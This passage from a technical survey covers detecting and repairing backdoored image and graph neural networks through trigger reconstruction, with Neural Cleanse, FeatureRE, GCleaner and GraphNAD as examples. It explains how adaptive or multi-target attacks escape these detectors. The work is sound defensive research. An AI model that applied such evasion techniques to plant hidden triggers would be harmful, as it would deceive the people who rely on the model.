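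Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, propose a way to separate these natural routes from planted ones. The defender uses clean images of a class to identify the internal features by which the model normally recognises it, then adds a penalty to the Neural Cleanse objective that discourages triggers from producing those features. The penalty makes a natural route to "8" harder to find because that route has to use the features of an 8, whereas a planted trigger can reach the class without them.

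Yang, Miller and Kesidis prove that this works in an idealised linear classifier. In that setting, the score for a clean class depends only on its own training examples, so excluding everything that resembles them leaves the search nothing to exploit. The target class's score also includes a contribution from the trigger, which remains after the exclusion. In a deep network the separation is only approximate, although they report that the penalty improved several detectors on three image datasets.

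### FeatureRE

Some triggers change almost every pixel, for example by warping the image slightly or applying a colour filter, so no small mask can represent them. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with FeatureRE, which looks for a compact trigger in the model's internal features instead of in the image's pixels.

They examined backdoored image models and found that triggered images gave similar values to a small group of neurons, whatever else the images contained. FeatureRE searches for such a group. It splits the model into two parts: $A$ turns an image into internal features, and $B$ turns those features into a class. The defender trains a small network $F$ that alters images and, at the same time, searches for a mask $m$ over the features. If $a=A(x)$ contains the features of a clean image, the objective is

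$$\min_{F,\,m}\; \ell\Big(y,\; B\big((1-m)\odot a + m\odot t\big)\Big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $t$ is the average of the masked features over the altered images. In other words, the defender overwrites a few of a clean image's features with the values that $F$ produces and checks whether the model now predicts $y$.

Three limits keep the search from finding trivial answers. The altered image must stay close to the original, the selected features must have nearly the same values in every altered image, and by default the mask can cover only about 5 per cent of the features. FeatureRE therefore assumes that the backdoor occupies a small, separable set of features and that the trigger does not change the image too much overall, rather than assuming that the trigger is a small patch.

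FeatureRE also drops the comparison between classes. It flags a class if the reconstructed feature trigger succeeds more than 80 per cent of the time. In one experiment, the trigger caused images of each class to be classified as the next class, so every class was a target. FeatureRE still judged 18 of 20 models correctly.

FeatureRE's average detection accuracy was 93 per cent in the main comparison, with ten clean images per class. Its advantage came from triggers that are not patches. K-Arm, a faster relative of Neural Cleanse, classified all 40 CIFAR-10 models correctly when the trigger was a patch, but its accuracy was only 50 per cent with colour filters and 73 per cent with warping. FeatureRE's accuracy on the three trigger types was 98, 93 and 93 per cent respectively. To repair a model, the defender reverses the sign of the selected features, which reduced the average attack success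 rate from 96.76 to 0.26 per cent and barely affected clean accuracy.

An attacker who knows about FeatureRE can train the model to mix the trigger's features with ordinary ones. This cut detection accuracy to 65 per cent, where guessing would give 50, but also lowered the model's accuracy on clean inputs from 94 to 87 per cent. FeatureRE's 93 per cent detection accuracy is a result from 2022, against the attacks of that time.

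### Image detectors in 2025 and 2026

The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that ran competitions to detect backdoored models. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew. The organisers hid the test models from the teams, which makes these results more convincing than most.

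They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. In four rounds on image classifiers in 2020 and 2021, the team from Purdue University scored between 0.90 and 0.92. Trigger inversion also did well in several later rounds on object detection and language models, but none of the listed results are for GNNs.

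The Purdue team's K-Arm speeds up the search by switching between classes rather than finishing one before starting the next. It keeps returning to whichever class looks most promising, based on how small its trigger is and how fast the trigger is shrinking. This cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with two earlier methods, one of them Neural Cleanse. Reese and colleagues still list computational demands as a limitation, along with large or inconsistent triggers and classes with several triggers. They also consider the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem.

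More recent detectors still search for a trigger for each class but change what they look for. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) studies CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after an outside company has adapted it to a customer's task. For each class, the detector searches for a faint change to the whole image, with the same strict limit on how much any pixel can change. Trigger size therefore no longer distinguishes the classes, so the detector looks for a class whose trigger has an unusually high ASR and an unusually low loss.

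The detector classified 47 of 50 models correctly using 1,000 unlabelled images, and its AUC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for an adapted version of Neural Cleanse. The attacks included several faint or image-wide triggers, which Neural Cleanse was not designed to find, so its low score reflects its own assumptions more than the limits of reconstruction in general. When Jindal and colleagues trained a model to respond only to the exact trigger, the reconstructed triggers became about 20 per cent less successful, but the detector still found the backdoors reliably. Retraining with the reconstructed triggers reduced the average attack success rate from 84 to 6 per cent.

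DeBackdoor instead makes random changes to a candidate trigger and keeps those that raise a smoothed version of the ASR. Early on, it sometimes accepts a worse trigger to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum. The defender still has to supply the right template for the trigger. With a warping template, the best triggers it found for clean models succeeded less than half the time on average, while those for backdoored models succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time.

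The number of queries such a search needs depends on both the strength of the backdoor and the classes the model returns after failed attempts. Hwang and Seok built two sets of 48 possible models in which every candidate trigger had the same success rates. In the worst case, an ideal defender needed 5 queries to find a working trigger in the first set and 15 in the second. The first set was easier because the class returned after a failed attempt could rule out half of the main group of possible models at once, whereas in the second set it might rule out only one model. A defender who learned only whether each attempt had reached the target class needed 47 queries for either set.

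## Reconstructing triggers in graphs

Neural Cleanse gradually adjusts a mask and a pattern, each with an entry for every pixel. A graph has no pixel grid, so a defender has to replace several parts of this search to run it on graphs. Workable replacements exist, but each has a drawback.

### Why the image method does not carry over directly

Gradient descent needs small steps, but a link is either present or absent and can't be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can. The defender therefore usually lets each possible link in the trigger take any value between 0 and 1 during the search, then rounds the values at the end. Message passing still works with fractional links, which scale down what a neighbour contributes, but rounding them can change the trigger. If four links of strength 0.5 are enough to make the model predict a class, rounding them down removes the trigger, and rounding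 them up makes it twice as large as the search recorded. GCleaner, the repair method for GNNs mentioned earlier, instead rounds the links whenever the model makes a prediction but computes the gradient as though they were still fractional. This always produces a real graph, but the gradient is computed for a slightly different problem and can point in the wrong direction.

Position is harder to handle because graphs have no fixed positions, so the defender has to decide, for each graph, which nodes the trigger should replace. In the GTA attack, Xi and colleagues replace the part of the graph that most resembles the trigger, which keeps the change small. Even checking whether a graph contains an exact copy of a given pattern is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every input. Xi and colleagues use a search that drops a partial match once it is worse than the best match so far, and they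 have to repeat it as the trigger changes. A faster option is to choose the position once, independently of the trigger, using a tool that estimates how much each node contributed to the model's prediction.

The number of nodes in a trigger cannot change gradually either, so defenders tend to fix it in advance. Zhang and colleagues, who designed GCleaner, tried seven sizes on AIDS, a dataset of molecules. With a one-node trigger, the attack still succeeded 23 per cent of the time after the repair. With the largest trigger, the repair reduced clean accuracy to 81 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for one node.

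Then there is the matter of size. Neural Cleanse adds up the values in the mask, but a graph trigger can change both links and features, and these have no common unit. The usual answer is a separate penalty for each:

$$\text{size} = \lambda_A \times (\text{links changed}) + \lambda_X \times (\text{total change in features}).$$

The defender has to choose the two weights, and the choice can determine which class looks suspicious. Suppose reaching class A takes three changed links, while reaching class B takes one changed link and a total feature change of 4. With a link weight of $\lambda_A=1$ and a feature weight of $\lambda_X=0.25$, the trigger sizes are 3 for A and 2 for B, so B has the smaller trigger. With both weights at 1, the sizes are 3 and 5, so A has the smaller trigger. Recording an account's age in months instead of years would have a similar effect.

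Attacks such as GTA vary the trigger between victims, so there may be no single pattern to find. The defender can train a trigger generator instead. But a generator is more flexible than a fixed pattern, so it can more easily push inputs into any class, even in a clean model, and the target class may stand out less as a result.

### A graph version of Neural Cleanse

Xi and colleagues built such a search in 2020 to test whether it would catch their own attack. For each class $y$, the defender looks for the trigger $g_t$ that moves graphs from the other class into $y$ at the lowest total cost:

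$$\min_{g_t} \sum_{G \in D_{\bar y}} \; \min_{g \subset G} \Delta(g_t, g) \quad \text{such that the model predicts } y \text{ for every altered graph.}$$

$D_{\bar y}$ is the set of clean graphs outside class $y$, and $g$ is the part of $G$ that the trigger replaces. The term $\Delta$ adds up the absolute differences in links and features between the old and new nodes, with equal weight on both.

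Xi and colleagues ran three versions of the search. In the first, every graph received the same trigger. In the second, the trigger's links stayed the same but its features could vary from graph to graph, and in the third both could vary. The models predicted whether molecules were toxic, and the defender had 100 clean graphs from each of the two classes. The researchers compared a clean model with three backdoored ones, one attacked with GTA and two with simpler methods that use a fixed trigger. The target was always class 1.

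They reported no anomaly index because it cannot single out either of two classes. Instead, they compared the costs for the two classes with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The null hypothesis was that the target class has lower costs, so a small p-value is evidence against a backdoor.

| Search | Clean model | Fixed-trigger attack I | Fixed-trigger attack II | GTA |
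|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same trigger for every graph | $2.6\times10^{-9}$ | 1.0 | 0.18 | $5.4\times10^{-7}$ |
| Same links, features vary | $5.8\times10^{-11}$ | 1.0 | 0.26 | $1.3\times10^{-13}$ |
| Links and features vary | $1.9\times10^{-5}$ | 0.17 | 0.084 | $9.3\times10^{-4}$ |

The search separated both fixed-trigger attacks from the clean model but missed GTA. Even the two successes are less useful than they look, because a large p-value only means that the data are compatible with the target class being easier to reach, and 0.084 is close to the level at which many researchers would reject that hypothesis. Class 0 also seems to have been naturally easier to reach, given the tiny p-values for the clean model. A defender who did not know the target and suspected the easier class would have wrongly flagged class 0 as a backdoor target in the clean model.

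Xi and colleagues attribute the missed detection to GTA's varying triggers. This explains why a search for one fixed trigger failed, but it does not fully explain why the third search failed, since that search could also adapt the trigger to each graph. The extra freedom may have let the search reach both classes with small changes to the graphs. The changes needed did shrink as the searches became more flexible, in clean and backdoored models alike. Alternatively, GTA's triggers may not be small by this measure. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it covers one task and one target class.

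In *PoisonedGNN*, Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues (2023) attacked GNNs that inspect circuit designs for malicious hardware. They cited the GTA result and expected the same outcome from Neural Cleanse, because the size of their trigger varies from circuit to circuit. They did not run Neural Cleanse themselves.

### Defences against a backdoor used as a watermark

Xu also decided against running Neural Cleanse in a part of the 2024 thesis that uses backdoors for benign watermarking. The owner of a GNN plants a backdoor in it, and a suspect model that responds to the trigger is probably a copy. A thief who wants to remove the backdoor has the same task as a defender against a backdoor attack.

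Xu leaves Neural Cleanse out because it needs many input samples, which the thief would not have, and because it cannot reconstruct large triggers. Neither reason is entirely convincing. In the other tests, Xu gives the thief half of the test data, which is far more than GCleaner needs. The watermark for graph classification is large, a fully connected subgraph about a fifth the size of an average graph, but the one for node classification changes only 20 or 35 features, and nodes in Cora have 1,433. A stronger reason to leave Neural Cleanse out is that two of the three graph classification datasets have only two classes, so the anomaly index could not have worked on them.

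Xu tested five other ways of removing the watermark. The thesis uses "watermark accuracy" to mean attack success rate (ASR). In graph classification, training a new model to imitate the watermarked one and fine-tuning on clean data each lowered the ASR by at most five points. In node classification, the ASR rose slightly with both methods.

Pruning had mixed results. On NCI1, another dataset of molecules, removing 40 per cent of the parameters hardly changed the ASR. Removing 90 per cent cut it to 8 per cent in one model, but that model's accuracy fell to 51 per cent, no better than guessing between two classes. Xu concludes that a thief can prune away the watermark only by badly damaging the model. The results for CiteSeer, a citation network, do not really support this. Removing 90 per cent of the parameters from a GraphSAGE model (another common type of GNN) cut the ASR from 99 to 8 per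 cent but left clean accuracy at 72 per cent, only three points below the unpruned model's. Light pruning had raised accuracy to 80 per cent, which may be why Xu regards the loss as large.

Fine-tuning after pruning preserved accuracy better but left the watermark in place. On NCI1, the ASR was still 67 to 93 per cent after the thief removed 90 per cent of the parameters and retrained the rest. The fifth method, subsampling, is a version of randomized smoothing that classifies random fragments of each input. It lowered clean accuracy too much in graph classification. In node classification, where it keeps a random selection of each node's features, it greatly reduced the ASR with little effect on accuracy.

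The most informative test for trigger reconstruction involves a thief who has stolen some of the triggered examples and retrains the model on them with their correct labels, as a defender could after reconstructing the trigger perfectly. In node classification, a little over a tenth of the triggered examples was enough to cut the ASR sharply, while accuracy held steady. In graph classification, the ASR eventually fell to zero, but one model's clean accuracy on NCI1 dropped by more than 30 per cent. Knowing the trigger is therefore not always enough to remove the backdoor without a large loss of accuracy, because how the model unlearns the trigger also matters.

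A model thief who has the triggered nodes may not need an optimiser to find a trigger in their features. *Watermarking Graph Neural Networks via Explanations for Ownership Protection* (2025) describes an attack on the node-level watermark that Xu and coauthors published in 2023. The attack looks for features that are almost constant and not zero across a suspicious group of nodes, and sets them to zero. It then relabels the nodes with the model's new predictions and fine-tunes the model on the corrected data. A defender with only the finished model has no such group to examine and has to search for the trigger.

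### How GCleaner recovers a trigger

GCleaner starts from the observation that backdoored models represent different triggered graphs similarly. Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the pooled vectors, or embeddings, of different graphs. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In four backdoored models, it averaged 0.79 to 0.91 for triggered graphs, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for graphs without a trigger. The trigger seems to override most of the differences between graphs.

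The defender therefore searches for a subgraph that gives different graphs nearly the same embedding. For each clean graph, GNNExplainer estimates how much each node contributes to the model's prediction. GCleaner passes the features of the $n$ least important nodes to a generator, which outputs new features for them and new links between them. If the modified nodes then dominate the prediction, the generator has found a powerful trigger.

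Let $G'_p$ be clean graph $p$ with its generated trigger, and let $F(G'_p)$ be its embedding. For a batch $B$ of graphs, training adjusts the generator's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\sum_{p\in B}\sum_{q\in B} \max\Big(0,\; T - \cos\big(F(G'_p),\,F(G'_q)\big)\Big).$$

The loss falls as the embeddings become more alike and reaches zero once every pair's similarity is at least the threshold $T$. The loss printed in the paper has an extra minus sign that would push the embeddings apart, contrary to the paper's explanation.

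This loss contains no class label, so the defender does not need to know the target class or search for each class separately. But the loss is designed for a single target. If a model has two, a generator that sends half of the graphs to each scores worse than one that sends them all to the same class. The search therefore tends to settle on one target, and the method has no step for finding a second.

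The loss also doesn't penalize the trigger's size, which avoids having to weigh links against features. But without a penalty, the generator can produce extreme feature values. In a GNN that sums its node vectors, a few nodes with such values could dominate the sum for almost any graph, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

Placing the trigger on unimportant nodes turned out to matter for the repair. On AIDS, Zhang and colleagues compared this with putting the trigger on random nodes:

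| Attack | ASR of recovered trigger, random nodes | ASR after repair, random nodes | ASR of recovered trigger, unimportant nodes | ASR after repair, unimportant nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | 95.8 | 15.3 | 98.4 | 6.6 |
| GTA | 100.0 | 17.5 | 100.0 | 2.0 |
| Exp-BA | 88.6 | 19.1 | 97.7 | 6.8 |
| Motif-BA | 82.2 | 30.8 | 79.7 | 4.1 |

Exp-BA uses an explanation tool to position its trigger. Motif-BA builds its trigger from small patterns of links, chosen by how often they occur in the data. All figures are percentages.

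Recovered triggers worked well as triggers on both random and unimportant nodes, but those on random nodes were much less useful for repair. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random placement may find natural weaknesses of the model instead of the planted backdoor. However, in three of the four attacks they measured, triggers on random nodes produced embeddings closer to those of the attacker's trigger than triggers on unimportant nodes did. The similarity of these embeddings therefore does not predict how useful a recovered trigger is for repair.

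### Unlearning the trigger

The defender next makes two copies of the backdoored model. One copy, the teacher, gets some fine-tuning on clean graphs and then stays fixed. The other, the student, is the model under repair. If $s(G)$ and $t(G)$ are the class scores that the student and teacher give a clean graph $G$, and $G'$ is the same graph with the recovered trigger, the student minimises

$$\lVert s(G')-s(G)\rVert^2 + \lVert s(G)-t(G)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{l} \lVert H_l(G') - H_l(G)\rVert .$$

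The first term makes the student give the same answer with and without the trigger. Used alone, this term could damage the model, since a student that gave every graph the same scores would satisfy it perfectly. The second term prevents this by keeping the student close to the teacher on clean graphs. In the third term, $H_l$ is a heat map of how much each node influences the class score at layer $l$. This term discourages the student from shifting its attention to the trigger nodes, even if its final answer is correct.

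An experiment on the AIDS dataset, with a random subgraph as the trigger, shows what each term contributes. The first term cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 96 to 10 per cent, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 97 to 79 per cent. Adding the second term restored accuracy to 92 per cent and raised the ASR to 13 per cent. With all three terms, the ASR was 7 per cent and accuracy was 95 per cent.

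### GCleaner's results

In the main tests, the attacker poisoned 5 per cent of the training graphs with triggers about a fifth the size of an average graph. The defender had clean graphs equal to 3 per cent of the dataset, or about 60 of the 2,000 in AIDS. The table gives ASRs before and after repair (in per cent) and the largest loss of clean accuracy under any of the four attacks (in percentage points).

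| Dataset | Classes | Random subgraph | GTA | Exp-BA | Motif-BA | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 2 | 79.0 → 0.0 | 91.2 → 3.4 | 84.7 → 0.4 | 86.1 → 0.7 | 1.5 |
| COLLAB | 3 | 77.5 → 2.5 | 83.1 → 2.0 | 79.4 → 3.3 | 81.5 → 4.9 | 1.9 |
| AIDS | 2 | 95.8 → 6.6 | 99.0 → 2.0 | 96.8 → 6.8 | 95.9 → 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Fingerprint | 4 | 94.3 → 6.9 | 100.0 → 6.9 | 97.9 → 3.1 | 99.0 → 5.2 | 2.0 |

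GCleaner did far better than the methods Zhang and colleagues compared it with. Against GTA on AIDS, for instance, pruning left an ASR of 97 per cent and randomized smoothing 80 per cent. GCleaner also worked against GTA's changing triggers, where the graph version of Neural Cleanse had failed, although it only had to remove the backdoor, not identify the target class.

The Bitcoin results are the least convincing. The repaired models had a clean accuracy of about 68 per cent, but 72 per cent of the graphs belong to class 0, so a model that always predicted class 0 would be more accurate. It would also have an ASR of zero, because the target was class 1. The other three datasets do not have this problem.

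Clean graphs from other datasets worked nearly as well. When the defender repaired the AIDS models with graphs from NCI1 or COLLAB, the attack success rate fell to between 9 and 13 per cent, and accuracy was between 88 and 93 per cent. The substitute graphs must have the same number of features per node as the AIDS graphs.

GCleaner found larger triggers easier to recover, whereas Neural Cleanse fails on them. GCleaner does not look for a small trigger, and a large one gives its search a clearer signal. Higher poisoning rates also helped. When Zhang and colleagues varied the rate from 1 to 9 per cent on the AIDS dataset, GCleaner did best above 7 per cent, because a stronger backdoor is easier to recover.

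They also tested an attacker who knows about GCleaner and trains the model to give triggered graphs dissimilar embeddings. On AIDS, the attacker could not do this while keeping both ASR and clean accuracy high. Zhang and colleagues argue that making the embeddings dissimilar conflicts with making the attack succeed, since graphs that the model assigns to the same target class tend to have similar embeddings. When the embeddings did become dissimilar, unlearning no longer removed the backdoor completely.

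### Repairing a model without a diagnosis

Neural Cleanse and its graph version test whether a model has a backdoor. GCleaner repairs a model that the defender already suspects, without determining whether it has one.

Turning GCleaner into a detector would require a measurement that differs between clean and backdoored models. One candidate is the similarity between embeddings. In a clean model, adding a trigger gave an average similarity of only 0.42, far below the 0.79 to 0.91 in backdoored models. But that trigger did not come from a search on the clean model. Zhang and colleagues do not report what GCleaner would recover from a clean model, where a generator that can produce extreme features might also reach a high similarity. Without that comparison, a successful search cannot count as evidence of a backdoor.

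If a repair barely reduces accuracy, a defender could apply it to every model without diagnosing each one first, and might not even need to recover the trigger. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, by Zhang and colleagues, a group that overlaps with GCleaner's, presents GraphNAD, which also trains the suspect model to imitate a fine-tuned copy. The suspect model learns to match how the copy weighs different parts of a graph in its intermediate layers, and how those weights change from one layer to the next. With 3 per cent clean data, GraphNAD brought the ASR below 5 per cent while reducing accuracy by less than five points. Simpler imitation did much worse against GTA on protein graphs, leaving an ASR of 41 to 79 per cent with 5 per cent clean data, depending on the type of GNN.

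GraphNAD repairs models about as well as GCleaner, so diagnosis is a stronger reason than repair to reconstruct triggers in graphs. A defender who repairs a model with GraphNAD never learns which class the attacker wanted or whether there was an attack at all. That information matters to someone deciding whether to trust a supplier's other models.

Recent image detectors can diagnose a backdoor from the finished model. Jindal and colleagues imagine an outside security firm that receives the model, its weights and a list of possible target classes, and supplies its own unlabelled images. GCleaner's results with borrowed graphs suggest that a firm inspecting GNNs could also use outside data. But the image detector limits pixel changes, and a similar limit for graphs would again have to weigh changes to links against changes to features.

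Access to the poisoned training graph makes recovery and repair easier. In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, Yang and colleagues look for labelled nodes that seem to be victims and trace the nodes that influence them. This recovers the attacker's actual trigger nodes without assuming how many there are. If the suspected victims have different labels, the defender recovers and unlearns a trigger for each label separately, so the search does not miss a second target class just because it has already found the first.

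GCleaner has no equivalent step and works only for graph classification. The One-to-N and N-to-One attacks in the 2023 poster target node classification, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

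## Why reconstruction can find one target of a One-to-N attack and miss the others

Unlike GCleaner, Neural Cleanse searches for each class separately, so it ought to come across every target of a One-to-N attack. It can still report only one, because each class also has to fail the outlier test. Written as a cutoff, with $s_y$ the mask size for class $y$ and $M$ the median, the test flags a class if

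$$s_y < M - 2\times 1.4826\times \mathrm{MAD} \approx M - 2.97\,\mathrm{MAD}.$$

The defender finds some targets and misses others when their masks fall on both sides of this cutoff, and having many targets lowers the cutoff. The targets may also need triggers of different sizes, a search may end at the wrong trigger, or the defender may stop after the first success. Most of the evidence concerns the number of targets, and nearly all of it comes from work on images.

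### Many targets lower the cutoff

In an invented example, a model has seven classes whose masks have sizes 20, 25, 30, 35, 100, 105 and 110, and the four smallest belong to targets. The median is 35, the distances from it are 15, 10, 5, 0, 65, 70 and 75, and the MAD is 15. The smallest mask has an anomaly index of $15/(1.4826\times 15)\approx 0.7$, and the other three targets have lower indexes, so Neural Cleanse flags nothing. The cutoff for mask size is negative, so no mask could be small enough to be flagged. The clean classes have indexes of 2.9 to 3.4, but Neural Cleanse doesn't flag them because their masks are larger than the median.

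If the class with a mask size of 35 were clean and had a mask size of 115 instead, the median would rise to 100, the three remaining targets would score between 3.1 and 3.6, and Neural Cleanse would flag them all. So when the targets have similar mask sizes, adding one more tends to hide all of them.

Neural Cleanse also flags a class only if its mask is smaller than the median. On a seven-class dataset such as Cora, it can therefore flag at most three classes, so it always misses at least one target of a four-target attack.

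Detection is even harder on PubMed, which has three classes. The middle mask is the median, so its anomaly index is 0, and Neural Cleanse doesn't flag masks larger than the median. It can therefore flag only the smallest mask, even if two or three classes are targets. The MAD equals the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring sizes, so the smallest mask stands out only if the gap below the median is at least about three times the gap above it. With two targets and invented sizes of 20, 25 and 100, the smallest mask scores 0.7, which is too low to flag. With one target and invented sizes of 20, 80 and 110, it scores 1.3, so Neural Cleanse would miss this ordinary One-to-One attack too.

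In datasets with many classes, the cutoff drops well before half of the classes are targets. Suppose the sizes of the clean masks follow a bell curve and the targets' masks are far smaller. With few targets, the cutoff is 2 standard deviations below the clean average. It falls to about 3 standard deviations below when 19 per cent of classes are targets, and to about 4.2 when 30 per cent are.

Wang and colleagues tested this on images by planting several backdoors in one model, each with its own target and trigger colours. The table gives the largest number of targets at which they could still detect an attack.

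| Model | Classes | Most targets with successful detection | Share of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 3 | 30.0% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 8 | 18.6% |
| PubFig | 65 | 24 | 36.9% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 375 | 29.2% |

The search kept working after the outlier test had failed. In the GTSRB traffic-sign model, every target still had a smaller mask than every clean class, and the reconstructed triggers looked like the originals. This is good evidence that having many targets can by itself defeat the comparison between classes.

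The experiment is less informative about partial detection. Wang and colleagues reported one index per model, based on its smallest mask, so the results do not show how many targets Neural Cleanse flagged. The YouTube Face figure also needs some caution, because the average attack success rate (ASR) had already begun to fall once more than 15.6 per cent of classes were targets. Finally, the experiment used separate triggers, whereas a One-to-N attack uses several values of the same trigger.

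### Targets that need changes of different sizes

The trigger values in a One-to-N attack can change the input by different amounts. In the three-class model described earlier, where the value $v$ of one feature selects the target, the model predicts class B once $v$ exceeds 0.75 and switches to C once $v$ exceeds 1.5. The smallest trigger for C is therefore twice the size of the smallest trigger for B.

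A difference like this can make the outlier test flag one target and miss another. Take another invented model with seven classes and mask sizes of 20, 75, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 115, where the two smallest belong to targets. The median is 100 and the MAD is 10, so the cutoff is about 70. The class with a mask of 20 has an index of 5.4, and Neural Cleanse flags it. The class with a mask of 75 has an index of 1.7 and passes. Only two of the seven classes are targets, so the median still comes from a clean class, and the defender misses the second target because reaching it takes a larger mask.

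Whether a higher trigger value produces a larger mask depends on the pixels the trigger replaces. Suppose the trigger is a 16-pixel square in the corner of the image, dark grey for one target and white for another. If the corner is black in every image, as in MNIST, the search can produce the dark grey with a white pattern and a mask value of 0.25 at each pixel, for a total mask size of 4. White needs a mask value of 1, for a total of 16. In photographs, the corner's brightness varies, so the mask value has to be close to 1 to produce the same grey every time, and both triggers need a mask size of about 16.

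Node features often resemble the black corner. In a citation network where each feature records a word, most nodes have a 0 for most features, so a higher trigger value is a larger change. Differences between trigger values could therefore matter more in graphs than in photographs, unless the search penalises only the number of features it changes and not how much it changes them.

The evidence for this cause is indirect. It comes from models with a single target, in which Neural Cleanse missed triggers that were large white squares. None of the studies below reports the mask size for every target of a One-to-N attack, which would be needed to settle the question.

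### Searches that end at the wrong trigger

Even if the planted trigger for a class is small, the search may not find it. For example, a model might predict B when $v$ is between 0.8 and 1.2, predict C when it is between 1.8 and 2.2, and otherwise ignore $v$. A search for C starts at $v=0$, where a small increase does not make C more likely. Values near 1 lead to B instead. The penalty on size then pushes $v$ back towards 0, and the search has to reach C by changing ordinary features. The result is about as large as a trigger for a clean class, so C looks clean.

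A detector can also make the opposite mistake and flag a clean model, because some classes are easy to reach even without a backdoor. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) reconstructs a separate trigger for each pair of source and target classes in an image model. In the paper's experiments, an outlier test on trigger size alone wrongly flagged all ten clean CIFAR-10 models. Small natural triggers are evidently common for individual pairs, but they are probably rarer for whole target classes, since a trigger then has to work on images from every other class.

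Wang and colleagues recovered the correct trigger for every target in their GTSRB models, which is evidence against this cause. But their triggers had mutually exclusive colours, so a search for one target's trigger was unlikely to confuse it with another's. The values of a One-to-N trigger differ only in degree, which makes confusion more likely.

### Stopping after the first target

A defender who only wants to decide whether to use a model can stop searching after confirming one target. Repairing the model requires finding the remaining targets too, because unlearning one trigger may leave the others working.

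Wang and colleagues tested a related case by planting nine white-square triggers in a GTSRB model, each in a different position but all leading to the same class. Every trigger had an ASR above 90 per cent. One round of detection and repair found and removed only one of them. After three rounds, all nine had an ASR below 5 per cent, so repairing the model against some triggers must have weakened others. The same approach also brought every trigger's ASR below 5 per cent on three other datasets.

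Unlearning one value of a One-to-N trigger might similarly weaken the rest, since they all use the same features. It might also leave the rest mostly intact, because a model that has learned to treat two values differently can learn to ignore just one of them. The nine squares don't show which would happen, because they all had the same colour and target.

### Tests against multi-target attacks

The most relevant image result for One-to-N is a single entry in a comparison of attacks in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, which lists the original One-to-N attack by Xue and colleagues as able to resist Neural Cleanse. That attack uses a visible patch in a fixed position, which is normally easy to reconstruct, so having several targets could well be the reason it resists. Another possibility is that the backdoor was too weak. With four targets on CIFAR-10, its average ASR was 87 per cent, while Neural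 Cleanse searches for a trigger that works on more than 99 per cent of images. Such a trigger would probably have to be larger than the planted one. In either case, the entry describes a complete miss rather than the detection of one target out of four.

The M-to-N attack kept the average anomaly index below 2. It hides a picture from the target class inside each image, so the change is spread across the image and differs each time. A search for a small fixed patch would work poorly here even with only one target. The same comparison lists two single-target attacks with similarly variable or invisible triggers as resistant to Neural Cleanse, so the result is weak evidence that having multiple targets helps an attack escape detection.

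*Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) went further and made every class a target. A trained generator produces a faint trigger for any image and any class the attacker chooses. Neural Cleanse missed the attack on all four datasets. Its outlier test had no clean class for comparison. However, the generator also spreads each trigger across the whole image by design, which would defeat a search for small masks even if some classes were clean.

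Doan, Lao and Li also built a simpler attack that stamps a different fixed patch for each class. Running Neural Cleanse on it would have separated the two explanations, but they present Neural Cleanse results only for Marksman and clean models. Many fixed triggers did prove hard to plant. At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, the patch attack's ASR was 49 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 per cent on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

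All-to-X attacks also have several targets, but they use one trigger at one value, and the target depends on the true class of the image. For example, the same white square might make the model classify cats as trucks and ships as dogs. Unlike in a One-to-N attack, the attacker cannot choose the target for a given image.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, reconstructed triggers for CIFAR-10 models with 1, 2, 5, 8 and 10 targets. With one target, the trigger reconstructed for that target was clearly the smallest. With two or more, all the reconstructed triggers were similar in size, and Neural Cleanse classified the models as clean.

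No small trigger sends every image to the same target, which explains the result better than the number of targets does. The number cannot be the whole explanation, because two targets out of ten classes is a smaller share than Neural Cleanse handled on MNIST. The square sends only some source classes to each target, so the search has to find another way to send the rest there. This weakness against source-specific backdoors, described earlier, does not apply to One-to-N attacks, where each value of the trigger is meant to work on inputs from any class.

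In the same study, Wang, Tian and colleagues measured ASR after Neural Cleanse tried to repair the models. At a poisoning rate of 0.6 per cent with simple mappings between classes, the average remaining ASR was 30 per cent with two targets, 70 per cent with five and 68 per cent with ten. The two-target result had a standard deviation of 30 points over five runs, which they explain by the defence sometimes succeeding. Some runs may also have removed one target and left the other, but they did not report ASR for each target.

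They did test One-to-N against another defence, which looks for inputs whose predictions stay the same when the defender amplifies some of the model's internal parameters. It reduced One-to-N's ASR to below 40 per cent with 2, 5, 8 and 10 targets, but All-to-X with ten targets still had an ASR of 72.5 per cent. One-to-N models seem to react to their trigger as strongly as single-target models do, so a defender could detect that reaction even when trigger sizes are misleading.

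No graph experiment covered so far directly shows partial detection. The graph version of Neural Cleanse was tested with one target and two classes. EUMC and BadImplant were tested against other kinds of defence, and the abstract of the 2023 poster on One-to-N attacks reports no defence results. The claim that reconstruction would find one target and miss the others on graphs is therefore a prediction, based on how the outlier test works and on failures with images.

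### Calibrating on clean models

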